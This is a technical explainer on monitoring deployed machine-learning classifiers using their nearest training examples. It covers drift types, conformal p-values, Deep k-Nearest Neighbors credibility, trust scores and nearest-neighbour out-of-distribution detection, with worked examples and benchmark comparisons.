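# Using nearest training examples to monitor deployed machine-learning models

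## What the nearest training examples can tell you about a live input

Monitoring a machine-learning model means checking that it still works after deployment. It is part of MLOps, the practice of deploying, monitoring and updating such models. One way to monitor a model is to find the few training examples most similar to each input it receives, called the input's training-data neighbours, and examine how close they are, how they are labelled and what a person makes of them. The idea comes from the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, a simple method that labels a new case using the most similar old ones. A big advantage of monitoring this way is that nobody needs to know the correct answer for the live input.

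### Why a deployed model can fail unnoticed

A model that has gone wrong usually keeps returning well-formed predictions on time, without the error message that ordinary software often gives when it fails. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls these cases "silent failures".

The obvious way to check a deployed model is to compare its predictions with the correct answers. This is easy for some products, such as internet advertising, where labels arrive automatically and almost immediately (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020, *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*). Most applications have to wait longer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives typical examples: a bank may confirm a fraud only when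 a chargeback arrives, a subscription service knows that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a lender waits months to see a default.

A standard classifier gives an answer for any input. It divides 100% of its confidence among its classes, which include "none of these" only if someone added it. Low confidence does not reliably mark unusual inputs either. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a very common family of neural networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and behaves linearly inside each one. If almost any input is scaled up far enough, it ends up in a region that extends to infinity, where one class's score outgrows the rest and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. The theorem does not apply directly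 to images, since pixel values have limits. The same paper shows, however, that when a network computes its output from distances to stored training points, its confidence far from the data is spread roughly equally across the classes.

*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage drift can do to detectors of synthetic speech. On the benchmark it came from, one detector had an error rate of 3.6% at the cut-off where false acceptances and false rejections balance. On recordings from an older benchmark, at a fixed cut-off, it accepted 59% of the fakes as genuine. A better cut-off would have reduced the error rate to about 8%, but finding that cut-off requires labelled recordings.

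So engineers monitor the inputs instead, but Leest and colleagues describe the usual input metrics as only weakly correlated with real losses in performance. There is also little evidence from live systems. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool, and nine of them tested it in live production.

### Three ways live data can change

Distribution shift, or drift, is any difference between the distribution of live data and that of the training data. If $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct answer, the probability of seeing them together is $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. Here $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the frequencies of the input and the answer, $p(y\mid x)$ is the chance of that answer given the input, and $p(x\mid y)$ is the chance of that input among all cases with that answer. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which of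 these four terms changes. *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) illustrates them with a spam filter.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, but not $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. For example, a spam filter's customers may start to receive much longer emails from other time zones, while what makes a message spam stays the same. The filter's rules may still hold, but it is now applying them to kinds of mail that were rare or absent in its training data.

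Label shift changes how common each class is, $p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Raschka's spam filter was trained on mail that was half spam and then used on mail that was one-tenth spam. If, hypothetically, the filter caught 90% of spam and wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate mail, about 95% of flagged messages would be spam in the first setting but only 67% in the second, even though each individual email would look as familiar as before.

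Concept drift changes the correct answer for a given input, $p(y\mid x)$. For example, emails might look the same as before, but a new spamming strategy has turned a once-innocent kind of message into spam. This is hard to detect without current labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives an extreme example in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight but the pictures stay the same, so nothing in the pictures could reveal the change. The nearest training examples would still be close to the input, and their labels would agree with the prediction, but those labels would be out of date.

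Real changes often mix all three, and some come from faults in the data pipeline. In a customer-churn example from Leest and colleagues, a failed join between two database tables fills users' activity counts with zeros, which looks exactly like customers losing interest. A neighbour search would not reveal the error, because it would place these users close to training records of people who had stopped using the service, and those records' labels would be wrong for the active customers.

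Some shifts cause degradation, a fall in the deployed model's accuracy, and others do not. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) start from this observation in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

### What "nearest" means

Most neighbour checks compare embeddings, because comparing two emails word by word, or two photographs pixel by pixel, is a poor guide to whether they are alike in any way that matters. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses internally to represent an input. Engineers often take it from the deployed model itself, just before the layer that produces the final answer. In the speech detectors, each embedding has 1,024 numbers.

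Two distances are in common use. For embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$d_{\text{Euclidean}}=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2},\qquad d_{\text{cosine}}=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them, measured from the origin. The points (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a Euclidean distance of 12.7 and a cosine distance of zero, so the choice of measure can change which training examples count as nearest.

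The reference set is the collection of stored examples that the search runs over, usually the training data. For each live input, the search returns the $k$ closest examples, and the neighbour distance is either the distance to the $k$-th of these or the mean distance to all $k$. One odd or mislabelled example can distort the result when $k$ is small, while a large $k$ makes rare but legitimate inputs look strange, because the search has to go outside a category with eight training examples to find fifty neighbours. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the guide to a software library for checking machine-learning data, lists $k=10$ and Euclidean distance as the defaults for the library's neighbour-based drift test.

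Searching a reference set of millions of examples for every prediction requires a specialised index, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that keeping personal training data indefinitely may break privacy rules. The embedding is a more serious limitation. If it doesn't encode the sender's address, a forged copy of a bank message will have the same embedding as the genuine one, and no choice of distance or $k$ will separate them.

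### From a distance to an alarm

To interpret a neighbour distance of 1.0, you need to know what distances are normal. You can measure these on a calibration set, which is held-out data from the same source as the training data, and then choose a threshold from the calibration distances. If you set it at the 95th percentile, about 5% of ordinary inputs will exceed it and cause false alarms. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more of the inputs that deserve attention.

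A threshold based on the training examples' own distances can be too strict, because the model has already been fitted to those examples and they can look more typical than any later input. Prokeš and colleagues calibrated on training data, but they measured distance from the centre of each class, adjusted for the spread of its examples. They set each class's threshold at the 95th percentile of its training recordings' distances. The monitor sent a recording for review if it lay outside both thresholds, or if it lay inside both and was therefore close to both genuine and fake speech. It flagged between 18% and 81% of unseen recordings from the detectors' own benchmarks. The researchers point to new speakers, new attack methods and a deliberately strict threshold as reasons. A calibration set held out from the training data would not have contained the new speakers or attacks either, so it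 could have prevented only some of these alerts.

A p-value puts the same comparison on a standard scale. It answers this question: if the live input came from the same source as the calibration data, how often would a distance this large turn up? Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compute it by counting, a recipe from the family of methods called conformal prediction. With $n$ calibration inputs and a live input at distance $d$,

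$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration inputs at distance } d \text{ or more}}{n+1}.$$

An ordinary input has at most a 5% chance of getting a $p$ of 0.05 or below. This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a team with an unlucky set can consistently see a higher rate of false alarms. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 96% chance that something is wrong with the input.

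False alarms become a bigger problem when there are many inputs. Suppose 10,000 emails arrive in a day, ten of them are unlike the training data, and the check catches all ten. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 500 ordinary emails, so only about one alarm in fifty is real. Bates and colleagues therefore look at the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms, which is closer to what the person reviewing them cares about.

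### One email and its three neighbours

Suppose the spam filter receives a message about a parcel held at customs, with a QR code for paying the fee. The filter's output is "not spam", with 97% confidence. A search with $k=3$ returns these training examples (all the numbers are invented):

| Retrieved training email | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fake courier notice with a link for paying a small fee | 0.9 | spam |
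| Genuine delivery notice with a tracking link | 1.0 | not spam |
| Fake tax-refund notice with a link to a form | 1.1 | spam |

Distance to the nearest training examples indicates whether the training set contains anything like this message. Its mean distance to its three nearest neighbours is 1.0. If three of 99 calibration emails were at least that far from their own three nearest neighbours, then $p=(1+3)/(99+1)=0.04$, and a 5% threshold flags the message as a possible out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike the data the model learned from. The flag is a reason to discount the 97%, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, since a real courier's redesigned template might be just as far from the training examples.

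The neighbours' **labels** can support the prediction or count against it. Neighbour agreement, the share of neighbours whose label matches the prediction, is one in three here. *MACEst (2021)* describes a finer measure, the trust score of Jiang and colleagues, which compares distances class by class. A score of 1 means that the input is as close to the other classes as to the predicted one, and 2 means that it is twice as close to the predicted one. Using only the single nearest email of each class, the score here is 0.9/1.0 = 0.9, which counts slightly against the filter's prediction. Labels have to be read together with distance, because even three matching labels would be weak support if the neighbours were far from the input.

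A person comparing the message with the three retrieved emails would probably notice the QR code, since all three contain an ordinary link instead. It looks as if the search matched on the talk of fees and official notices but found no counterpart for the QR code, the one unusual thing in the message, and neither number could have shown that.

Looking at the nearest examples can also reveal faults that their distances and labels don't. *DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022) describes how researchers early in the Covid-19 pandemic used a common set of chest scans as their healthy comparison group without realising that the patients were children. Their models learned to tell adults from children. Distances and labels would have looked fine on test data with the same flaw, but a doctor looking through the nearest "healthy" scans would have had a fair chance of spotting it.

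Seeing neighbours can also distort people's judgement, though. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 participants to predict whether a classifier would label a picture as baseball. In the last round of 20 pictures, participants who also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours got 14.3 predictions right on average, against 12.8 for those who saw the picture alone. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20, so a participant who always assumed it was right would have scored 14. When participants saw neighbours, their accuracy at labelling the pictures themselves fell from about 99% to about 93%. The experimenters chose pictures whose neighbours were often from the wrong class, so neighbours may mislead people less in everyday use. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts (2022)* reports a related effect from an earlier experiment by Kenny and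 colleagues, in which people who saw nearest neighbours alongside a classifier's mistakes judged the mistakes "less incorrect".

### One suspicious input, or a whole batch that has moved

In the email example, each alarm concerns a single message, and the natural response is to send that message to a person. A statistical drift test can check whether recent data as a whole has moved away from the training set by comparing two collections, for example last week's neighbour distances and the calibration distances. If this test raises an alarm, engineers look for a broken pipeline or consider retraining.

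A few bizarre emails among ten thousand ordinary ones barely change the overall distribution, so a batch test can pass even when the model handles those few badly. Checking each input separately can also miss a clear shift in the whole batch, because every email can be slightly further than usual from its nearest training examples and still fall below the single-input threshold.

The day's p-values can be pooled into a single verdict, for instance with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms, but the cut-off for the pooled score has to be adjusted. Bates and colleagues proved that the standard cut-off gives too many false alarms, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set and an unlucky set pushes them all in the same direction. With large samples and three live inputs for every calibration input, a pooled test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%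 without the adjustment, and the rate climbs towards 50% as the batch outgrows the calibration set.

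## Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and the labels behind a prediction

One in three of the parcel email's neighbours had the label that the filter predicted. That seems low, but it may be common for ordinary emails. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed a method, DkNN, that counts the neighbours that disagree with a prediction and uses a calibration set to work out how unusual that count is. DkNN looks for neighbours at every layer of a neural network, not just in the last embedding. It is now an older method, but researchers still build on its main ideas.

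### Counting disagreements at every layer

Each layer of a neural network turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, so each layer has its own embedding of the input. In an image classifier, the early layers pick up simple shapes and colours, while the output of the late layers is close to a final answer. Two images can therefore be close neighbours at one layer and far apart at another.

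Before deployment, DkNN runs the training set through the trained network once and stores every layer's output. The network needs no retraining. For each live input, DkNN finds the $k$ training examples with the most similar output at each layer, using cosine similarity. Early layers can output tens of thousands of numbers, so Papernot and McDaniel sped up the search with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts the stored outputs into buckets so that similar ones tend to land together. DkNN then compares the input's output only with those in the same bucket.

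DkNN then considers each possible answer in turn. For a candidate class $j$, it counts the neighbours at all layers that have some other label. This count is called the nonconformity of input $x$ with label $j$:

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\#\{\,i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\,\}$$

Here $l$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of $k$ labels found at layer $\lambda$. Nonconformity is the number of neighbours, across all layers, whose label differs from $j$. If a share $a$ of all the neighbours have label $j$, the nonconformity is $kl(1-a)$.

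The calibration set shows which counts are normal. DkNN computes the nonconformity of each calibration example with its correct label and collects the results in a set $A$. The p-value of class $j$ is the share of these counts that are at least as large as the live input's:

$$p_j(x)=\frac{\#\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}}{\#A}$$

This is almost the conformal formula of Bates and colleagues, but without the 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator. A p-value can therefore be exactly zero, though with hundreds of calibration examples the difference between the formulas is tiny.

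DkNN predicts the class with the largest p-value and reports two scores:

$$\text{confidence}=1-\text{second-largest } p_j(x),\qquad \text{credibility}=\text{largest } p_j(x).$$

Confidence is high when the training data count against every other answer, and credibility is high when they support the chosen one. A prediction can have high confidence and low credibility. If someone shows a digit classifier the letter B, the neighbours' labels may be so mixed that no digit gets a p-value above 0.02. Confidence is then at least 98%, because the training data count against every other digit, but credibility is at most 2%, because they count against the chosen digit too. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on a large majority of inputs, so they concentrated on credibility.

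### A case with three layers and five neighbours

Suppose a network with three layers receives a scruffy handwritten digit, and DkNN retrieves five neighbours at each layer (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | Labels of the five nearest training images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 9, 9, 7 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4, 9, 9 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 |

Six of the 15 labels are not 4, so the nonconformity of "4" is 6. It is 10 for "9", 14 for "7" and 15 for every other digit. Suppose the three largest nonconformities among 20 calibration images are 6, 8 and 11. Three of the 20 are at least 6, so "4" has a p-value of 3/20 = 0.15. Only one is at least 10, so "9" has a p-value of 0.05, and every other digit has a p-value of zero. DkNN predicts a 4, with 95% confidence and 15% credibility.

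Neighbour agreement is 60% here, and 17 of the 20 ordinary images scored higher. The main benefit of calibration is that it provides this comparison, because the same 60% might be normal on a harder task.

However, the total doesn't show where the disagreement occurred. Suppose all five neighbours were 4s at layer 1, four were at layer 2, and none were at layer 3, and the rest were 9s. DkNN's two scores would not change, but the network's own answer would probably be 9. Papernot and McDaniel search every layer because of cases like this. They argue that whenever a network makes a mistake, one of its layers must have moved the input away from its correct class. A difference between the network's answer and DkNN's is therefore itself a warning.

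Low credibility can also have different causes, which the score alone does not distinguish but the neighbors' labels often do. If the labels are split between 4 and 9, the image is probably a badly written digit. If they are scattered over eight different digits, it may not be a digit at all.

### Results on digits, house numbers and traffic signs

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). They searched over possible settings and chose 75 neighbours per layer, with calibration sets of 750 images each for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB.

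Accuracy barely changed when DkNN's predictions replaced the network's. It went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs.

They then gave the digit and house-number models images unlike their training data. Some showed things outside the models' classes, and the others were test images rotated by 45 degrees.

| Model trained on | Unusual input | Network's mean confidence | DkNN's mean credibility |
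|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters A to J in computer fonts | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | Photos of objects and animals | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

The paper's introduction summarizes this as credibility below 10%, compared with 20% to 50% for the ordinary network. However, credibility was below 10% only for the handwritten-digit model.

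These averages may also exaggerate DkNN's advantage. The network's confidence on ordinary test images was almost always above 80%, so an average confidence of 33% is already a strong sign of trouble, whereas credibility can be low even for ordinary images. Comparing the two scores for monitoring requires knowing how many unusual images each detects at the same false-alarm rate, which can't be worked out from the averages.

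Credibility also helped find labelling errors in the test sets. Papernot and McDaniel looked for images where DkNN gave high credibility to a class other than the official label. They found wrong or ambiguous labels among the digits and house numbers, such as a clear 4 labelled as a 9, but none among the traffic signs.

They also reported that DkNN offered some protection against images altered to fool the network, but Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) weakened that claim in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* by finding more effective attacks.

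### Why the ordinary network first looks better calibrated

A reliability diagram is a common way to check a confidence score. It groups test predictions by score and shows what share of each group was correct. If the scores are well calibrated, about 75% of the predictions scored between 70% and 80% are correct, and the bars of the diagram rise along the diagonal.

Papernot and McDaniel drew these diagrams for credibility and for the network's ordinary confidence, which comes from softmax, a final step that converts the network's class scores into percentages that add up to 100. Softmax appeared to do better because its bars were closer to the diagonal, but nearly all the test images were in the groups above 80%, so the lower bars were based on very few images. For the house numbers, many of which are hard to read, credibility was spread across the whole range. The researchers took this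 as a sign that credibility was better at separating easy images from difficult ones.

A more basic reason for the difference is that softmax confidence is meant to estimate the chance that a prediction is right, and credibility isn't. DkNN gets only 0.9% of the handwritten digits wrong, so even if all its mistakes were among the tenth of digits with the lowest credibility, it would still get 91% of that group right. A reliability diagram is therefore a poor test of credibility.

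### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, published a simpler check in the same year. Their trust score, which the parcel email has already illustrated, is a ratio of two distances:

$$\text{trust score}=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example, after a filter has removed outliers. The filter measures how far each training example is from its tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class, then drops a chosen fraction of the class, starting with the most isolated examples.

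The filter can change whether the trust score supports the prediction. The parcel email's score was 0.9/1.0 = 0.9, a mild warning. If the filter drops the fake courier notice at 0.9, the nearest spam is the tax-refund notice at 1.1, and the score rises to 1.1, which is mild support for "not spam". This change is an improvement if the courier notice had the wrong label, but harmful if the notice was an early example of a new kind of fraud.

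Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a sufficiently high score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class, and a sufficiently low score means it disagrees. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap, so a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

In their experiments on five small benchmark datasets, the trust score was consistently better than the classifier's own confidence at identifying right and wrong predictions, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or logistic regression. On larger image collections it gave little or no improvement, and the researchers call the result for one with 100 classes "essentially a negative result". They suggested using the score to detect distribution shift after deployment, but tested it only on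 data from the same source as the training data.

Neither the trust score nor DkNN measures how far an input is from the training data. An email at distances of 90 and 100 from the two classes has the same trust score as one at distances of 0.9 and 1.0. DkNN gives a distant neighbour's label the same weight as a close one's. A monitor that uses either method therefore also needs to check the distance.

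### When the calibration set no longer matches live data

Conformal prediction guarantees that the correct label gets a p-value of 0.05 or below for at most about 5% of inputs. Credibility is the largest p-value of any class, so on ordinary data it falls that low even less often. But as Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, the guarantee requires calibration and live examples to be exchangeable. Roughly, this means that shuffling the two sets together would make no statistical difference. People monitor a deployed model because they doubt that its live data meets this condition.

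Low p-values are still useful in that situation. If far more than 5% of live inputs have a credibility below 0.05, something has probably changed. High p-values are less reassuring, because the guarantee no longer limits how often the model is wrong after a shift. With concept drift, an input's credibility could even be 1 when its neighbours' labels are all out of date.

Label shift causes a different problem, because DkNN pools the calibration examples of all classes. Suppose 90% of calibration images belong to an easy class, in which 2% fall below the alarm threshold, and 10% belong to a hard class, in which 32% do. The overall alarm rate is 5%. If the hard class grows to half of the live images, the rate rises to 17%, even though the images within each class look the same as before. The alarm has detected a real change, but engineers could easily mistake it for the arrival of unfamiliar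 images.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Kaur and colleagues give the example of a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of cases. A method could meet a 90% target by succeeding on all of those cases and failing on all the difficult ones, where doctors most need help.

Systematic errors in the training labels can make a wrong prediction look well supported, whereas a few random errors among 75 neighbours hardly matter. If the people labelling a set of digits had marked every 7 with a crossbar as a 1, a new crossed 7 would have neighbours labelled 1, the network would predict 1, and credibility would be high. A calibration set labelled by the same people would contain the same mistake, so it would not reveal the error.

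Rare classes have the opposite problem. A class with 40 training examples can supply at most 40 of the 75 neighbours at any layer, so agreement can't exceed 53%, even for a typical input.

### Recent work that builds on these ideas

The recent method most similar to DkNN's credibility check is Prom, a tool for monitoring models that analyse or speed up computer programs. Prom, described in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (Wang, Lenihan and Wang, 2025), computes its own versions of confidence and credibility. Instead of counting neighbours' labels as DkNN does, it normally selects the half of the calibration set closest to the live input and gives the nearer examples more weight. It then compares the input only with examples that have the predicted label, which should reduce the false alarms that label shift causes. It decides whether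 to reject the prediction by a vote among four scoring rules.

Some models predict a number instead of a class, so there are no labels to count. For these models, Prom averages the known values of the three nearest calibration examples and treats a large gap between that average and the prediction as a warning.

Across 13 models, Prom caught 96% of wrong predictions on average and wrongly rejected 14% of correct ones. Wang and colleagues trained software-bug detectors on code from 2013 to 2020 and tested them on code from 2021 to 2023, where their average accuracy was only 13.5%. Prom caught every mistake, but a tool that rejected every prediction would have done the same. When the task was to choose between two kinds of processor, Prom again caught every mistake, but only 58% of its decisions to accept or reject were right. The most practical result was that the bug detectors' average accuracy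 rose to 72.5% after the researchers added correct labels for at most 5% of the flagged code samples and updated the detectors.

Other researchers have changed what the conformal step produces. *DANCE* (2026) lists every label found among an example's nearest neighbours as a possible answer. It uses the calibration set to choose how many neighbours to include so that the list contains the correct answer, say, 90% of the time. To detect drift itself, *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) replaces the class label with the time period in which an example was collected. If the method can confidently rule out one of the periods for an example, that example belongs to a part of the data that has drifted.

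Kaur and colleagues combine the trust score with the classifier's confidence to find cases where the classifier is probably overconfident, and adjust the list of possible answers accordingly. On photographs of skin conditions, this made the lists more reliable across skin types without using any information about skin type.

The trust score by itself has not performed well on modern image models. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested it on five networks under 77 kinds of shift, including blurred, noisy and artistic images. They measured how well each score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. On their main measure, the trust score matched or beat plain softmax confidence in only 130 of the 385 combinations of network and shift. It did so in 17 on a second measure, AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen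 wrong one.

Shin and Kim's explanation is that the network's confidence already contains most of what neighbours reveal about the boundaries between classes, so adding it again helps little. Their own method, CANARY, first removes the 512 directions in which the training embeddings vary most, since these largely reflect differences between classes. In what remains, it measures the distance from the input to the 100th-nearest training example of the predicted class, counting only examples that the network classified correctly. It converts this distance to a p-value, which it combines with softmax confidence.

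CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of the 385 combinations, though the gains were often very small. On a network whose confidence was relatively unreliable, its average AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.832 for softmax. On one whose confidence was good, the gain was less than 0.001. CANARY cannot detect a shifted image that looks typical of the wrong class.

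## Flagging inputs by their distance from the training data

DkNN and the trust score both need a separate check on distance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ignored the labels and used an input's distance from the training data as the score. Their score works with almost any trained classifier, and researchers still use it as a baseline for OOD detection.

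### From an embedding to a flag

The method takes each training example's embedding from the network's penultimate layer. It divides every embedding by its own length, so that all of them have length 1, and stores the results. It then does the same to each live input. If $\phi(x)$ is the network's embedding of input $x$, and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored embedding, then

$$z=\frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert},\qquad r_k(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

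The neighbour distance here is $r_k$, the Euclidean distance to the $k$-th nearest training example. The detector flags an input if $r_k$ is above a threshold, which Sun and colleagues set so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. Setting the threshold requires no examples of unusual inputs. For embeddings of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank the neighbours in the same order.

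Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for a training set of 50,000 small photographs and $k=1{,}000$ for ImageNet, which has about 1,000 images in each of its 1,000 classes. The mean distance to all $k$ neighbours worked about as well as the distance to the $k$-th. On ImageNet, searching a random 1% of the training images, with $k$ reduced to 10, works almost as well as searching all of them and needs much less computation.

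### Why normalisation and compact classes help

Dividing each embedding by its length matters because networks tend to give ordinary images longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and two long embeddings can be far apart even when they point in the same direction. Suppose two training images have embeddings (3, 4) and (15, 20). A new ordinary image at (12, 16) is 5 units from its nearest neighbour, while an unfamiliar image at (3, 0) is 4 units from its own, so the ordinary image looks more suspicious. After normalisation, both training images and the ordinary image are at (0.6, 0.8), so the ordinary image's distance is zero. The unfamiliar image is at (1, 0), which is 0.89 away. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, normalisation cut the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed from about 99% to 38%.

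The score also works better when each class forms a compact cluster, because this leaves more empty space for unfamiliar inputs to land in. Ordinary training only has to separate the classes, so each class can stay quite spread out on its side of the boundary. Supervised contrastive learning trains the network to put images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. This requires retraining the model, so a team that can only monitor someone else's model can't use it.

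### FPR95 and AUROC

Most papers on OOD detection report two figures, one of which is FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones, so lower is better. The false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%, the share of ordinary inputs that the detector rejects. The term "false positive" is confusing for anyone who monitors models, because here it means a missed detection. Researchers in this field count "ordinary" as the positive answer.

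The previous section used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well correct predictions were ranked above wrong ones. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is farther from the training data than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes.

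A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the neighbour score had an average AUROC of 0.946, but its FPR95 was 29%, meaning it failed to flag nearly three in ten unfamiliar images. Neither figure gives the share of a live system's alarms that would be real, because that also depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

### Neighbours against Mahalanobis distance

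The main rival was Mahalanobis distance, which compares an input with the centre of each class instead of with individual examples. It measures the gap in units of the normal variation in each direction:

$$d(z)=\min_c\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the centre of class $c$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much embeddings vary around their class centres in each direction and which directions vary together. Suppose embeddings typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another. An input 5 units from the centre is half a typical deviation away in the first direction, which is unremarkable, but five typical deviations away in the second, which is very unusual. Prokeš and colleagues' speech monitor measured distance in much the same way.

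Measuring an input's distance from the centre of each class works well if each class forms a single oval cloud (a Gaussian distribution). If a class has two separate clumps, its centre may be in the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar input that lands there will look typical. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their network's embeddings and found that the classes were not Gaussian. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples instead doesn't require assuming that classes have any particular shape.

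The table compares the two distances on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and gives the FPR95 for five collections of unfamiliar images. The two columns in each pair use the same network, so only the distance differs.

| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis, ordinary training | Neighbours, ordinary training | Mahalanobis, contrastive training | Neighbours, contrastive training |
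|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.24% | 27.97% | 1.51% | 2.42% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.73% | 18.50% | 6.09% | 1.78% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.02% | 24.68% | 33.60% | 20.06% |
| Textures | 23.21% | 26.74% | 12.98% | 8.09% |
| Places (Places365) | 83.50% | 47.84% | 28.41% | 23.02% |
| **Average** | **37.94%** | **29.15%** | **16.52%** | **11.07%** |

Neighbour distance has the better average with both training methods. With ordinary training, however, Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections, and on house numbers it missed only a third as many images as neighbour distance. Its average was worse because it did so badly on LSUN and Places365. The result for iSUN reversed when the training method changed. Neither distance is better everywhere, so a team that doesn't know what its unfamiliar inputs will look like can't be sure which to choose. Contrastive training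 made a bigger difference than the choice of distance.

On ImageNet with contrastive training, nearest-neighbour distance outperformed Mahalanobis distance, with an average FPR95 of 38.47% compared with 63.24%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to ImageNet's many classes and complex images, which make the Gaussian assumption behind Mahalanobis distance less realistic.

On an ordinarily trained ImageNet network, the neighbour score's advantage over methods that use the network's output was much less clear. Its average FPR95 was 55%, against 58% for the energy score, which combines all the class scores that go into softmax. The neighbour score was far better on textures, where it missed 11% of images and the energy score missed 54%, but it was worse on the other three collections.

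### Where the neighbour score ranks now

In *Back to the Basics*, Kuan and Mueller (2022) independently recommended a very similar score, the mean cosine distance to the ten nearest training images. They tested it on six pairs of datasets with two networks, the older ResNet-50 and the newer Swin Transformer. One hard case was telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs with 100 other classes. Researchers call inputs like these near-OOD because they resemble the training data, and they call very different inputs far-OOD.

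| Score, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | AUROC with ResNet-50 | AUROC with Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.927 | 0.969 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.870 | 0.990 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.939 | 0.992 |

The newer network improved every score, and the choice of distance then hardly affected the results. The number of neighbours also had little effect, since raising it from 5 to 100 never lowered the AUROC by more than about 0.04. Neighbour distance did not always score highest here either. When a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of clothing received handwritten digits, neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.997 for Mahalanobis distance.

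Four years later, Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared 11 existing methods on CIFAR-10. Neighbour distance came first, with an average AUROC of 0.897, and Mahalanobis distance came last, with 0.679. However, neighbour distance's lead came from images of random noise, on which it scored 0.991. On house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs, an ensemble of five networks, which flags inputs on which the networks disagree, did slightly better.

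Ray's method averaged 0.948. It applies Mahalanobis distance to normalised embeddings from two layers of the network and combines the result with other signals. The comparison is a little unfair because Ray trained the final step on house numbers and random noise. Both are also among the test sets, though with different images. A version trained without house numbers still averaged 0.938. Ray's network was also a more accurate classifier, at 93% compared with 87% for the network that supplied the neighbour score's embeddings.

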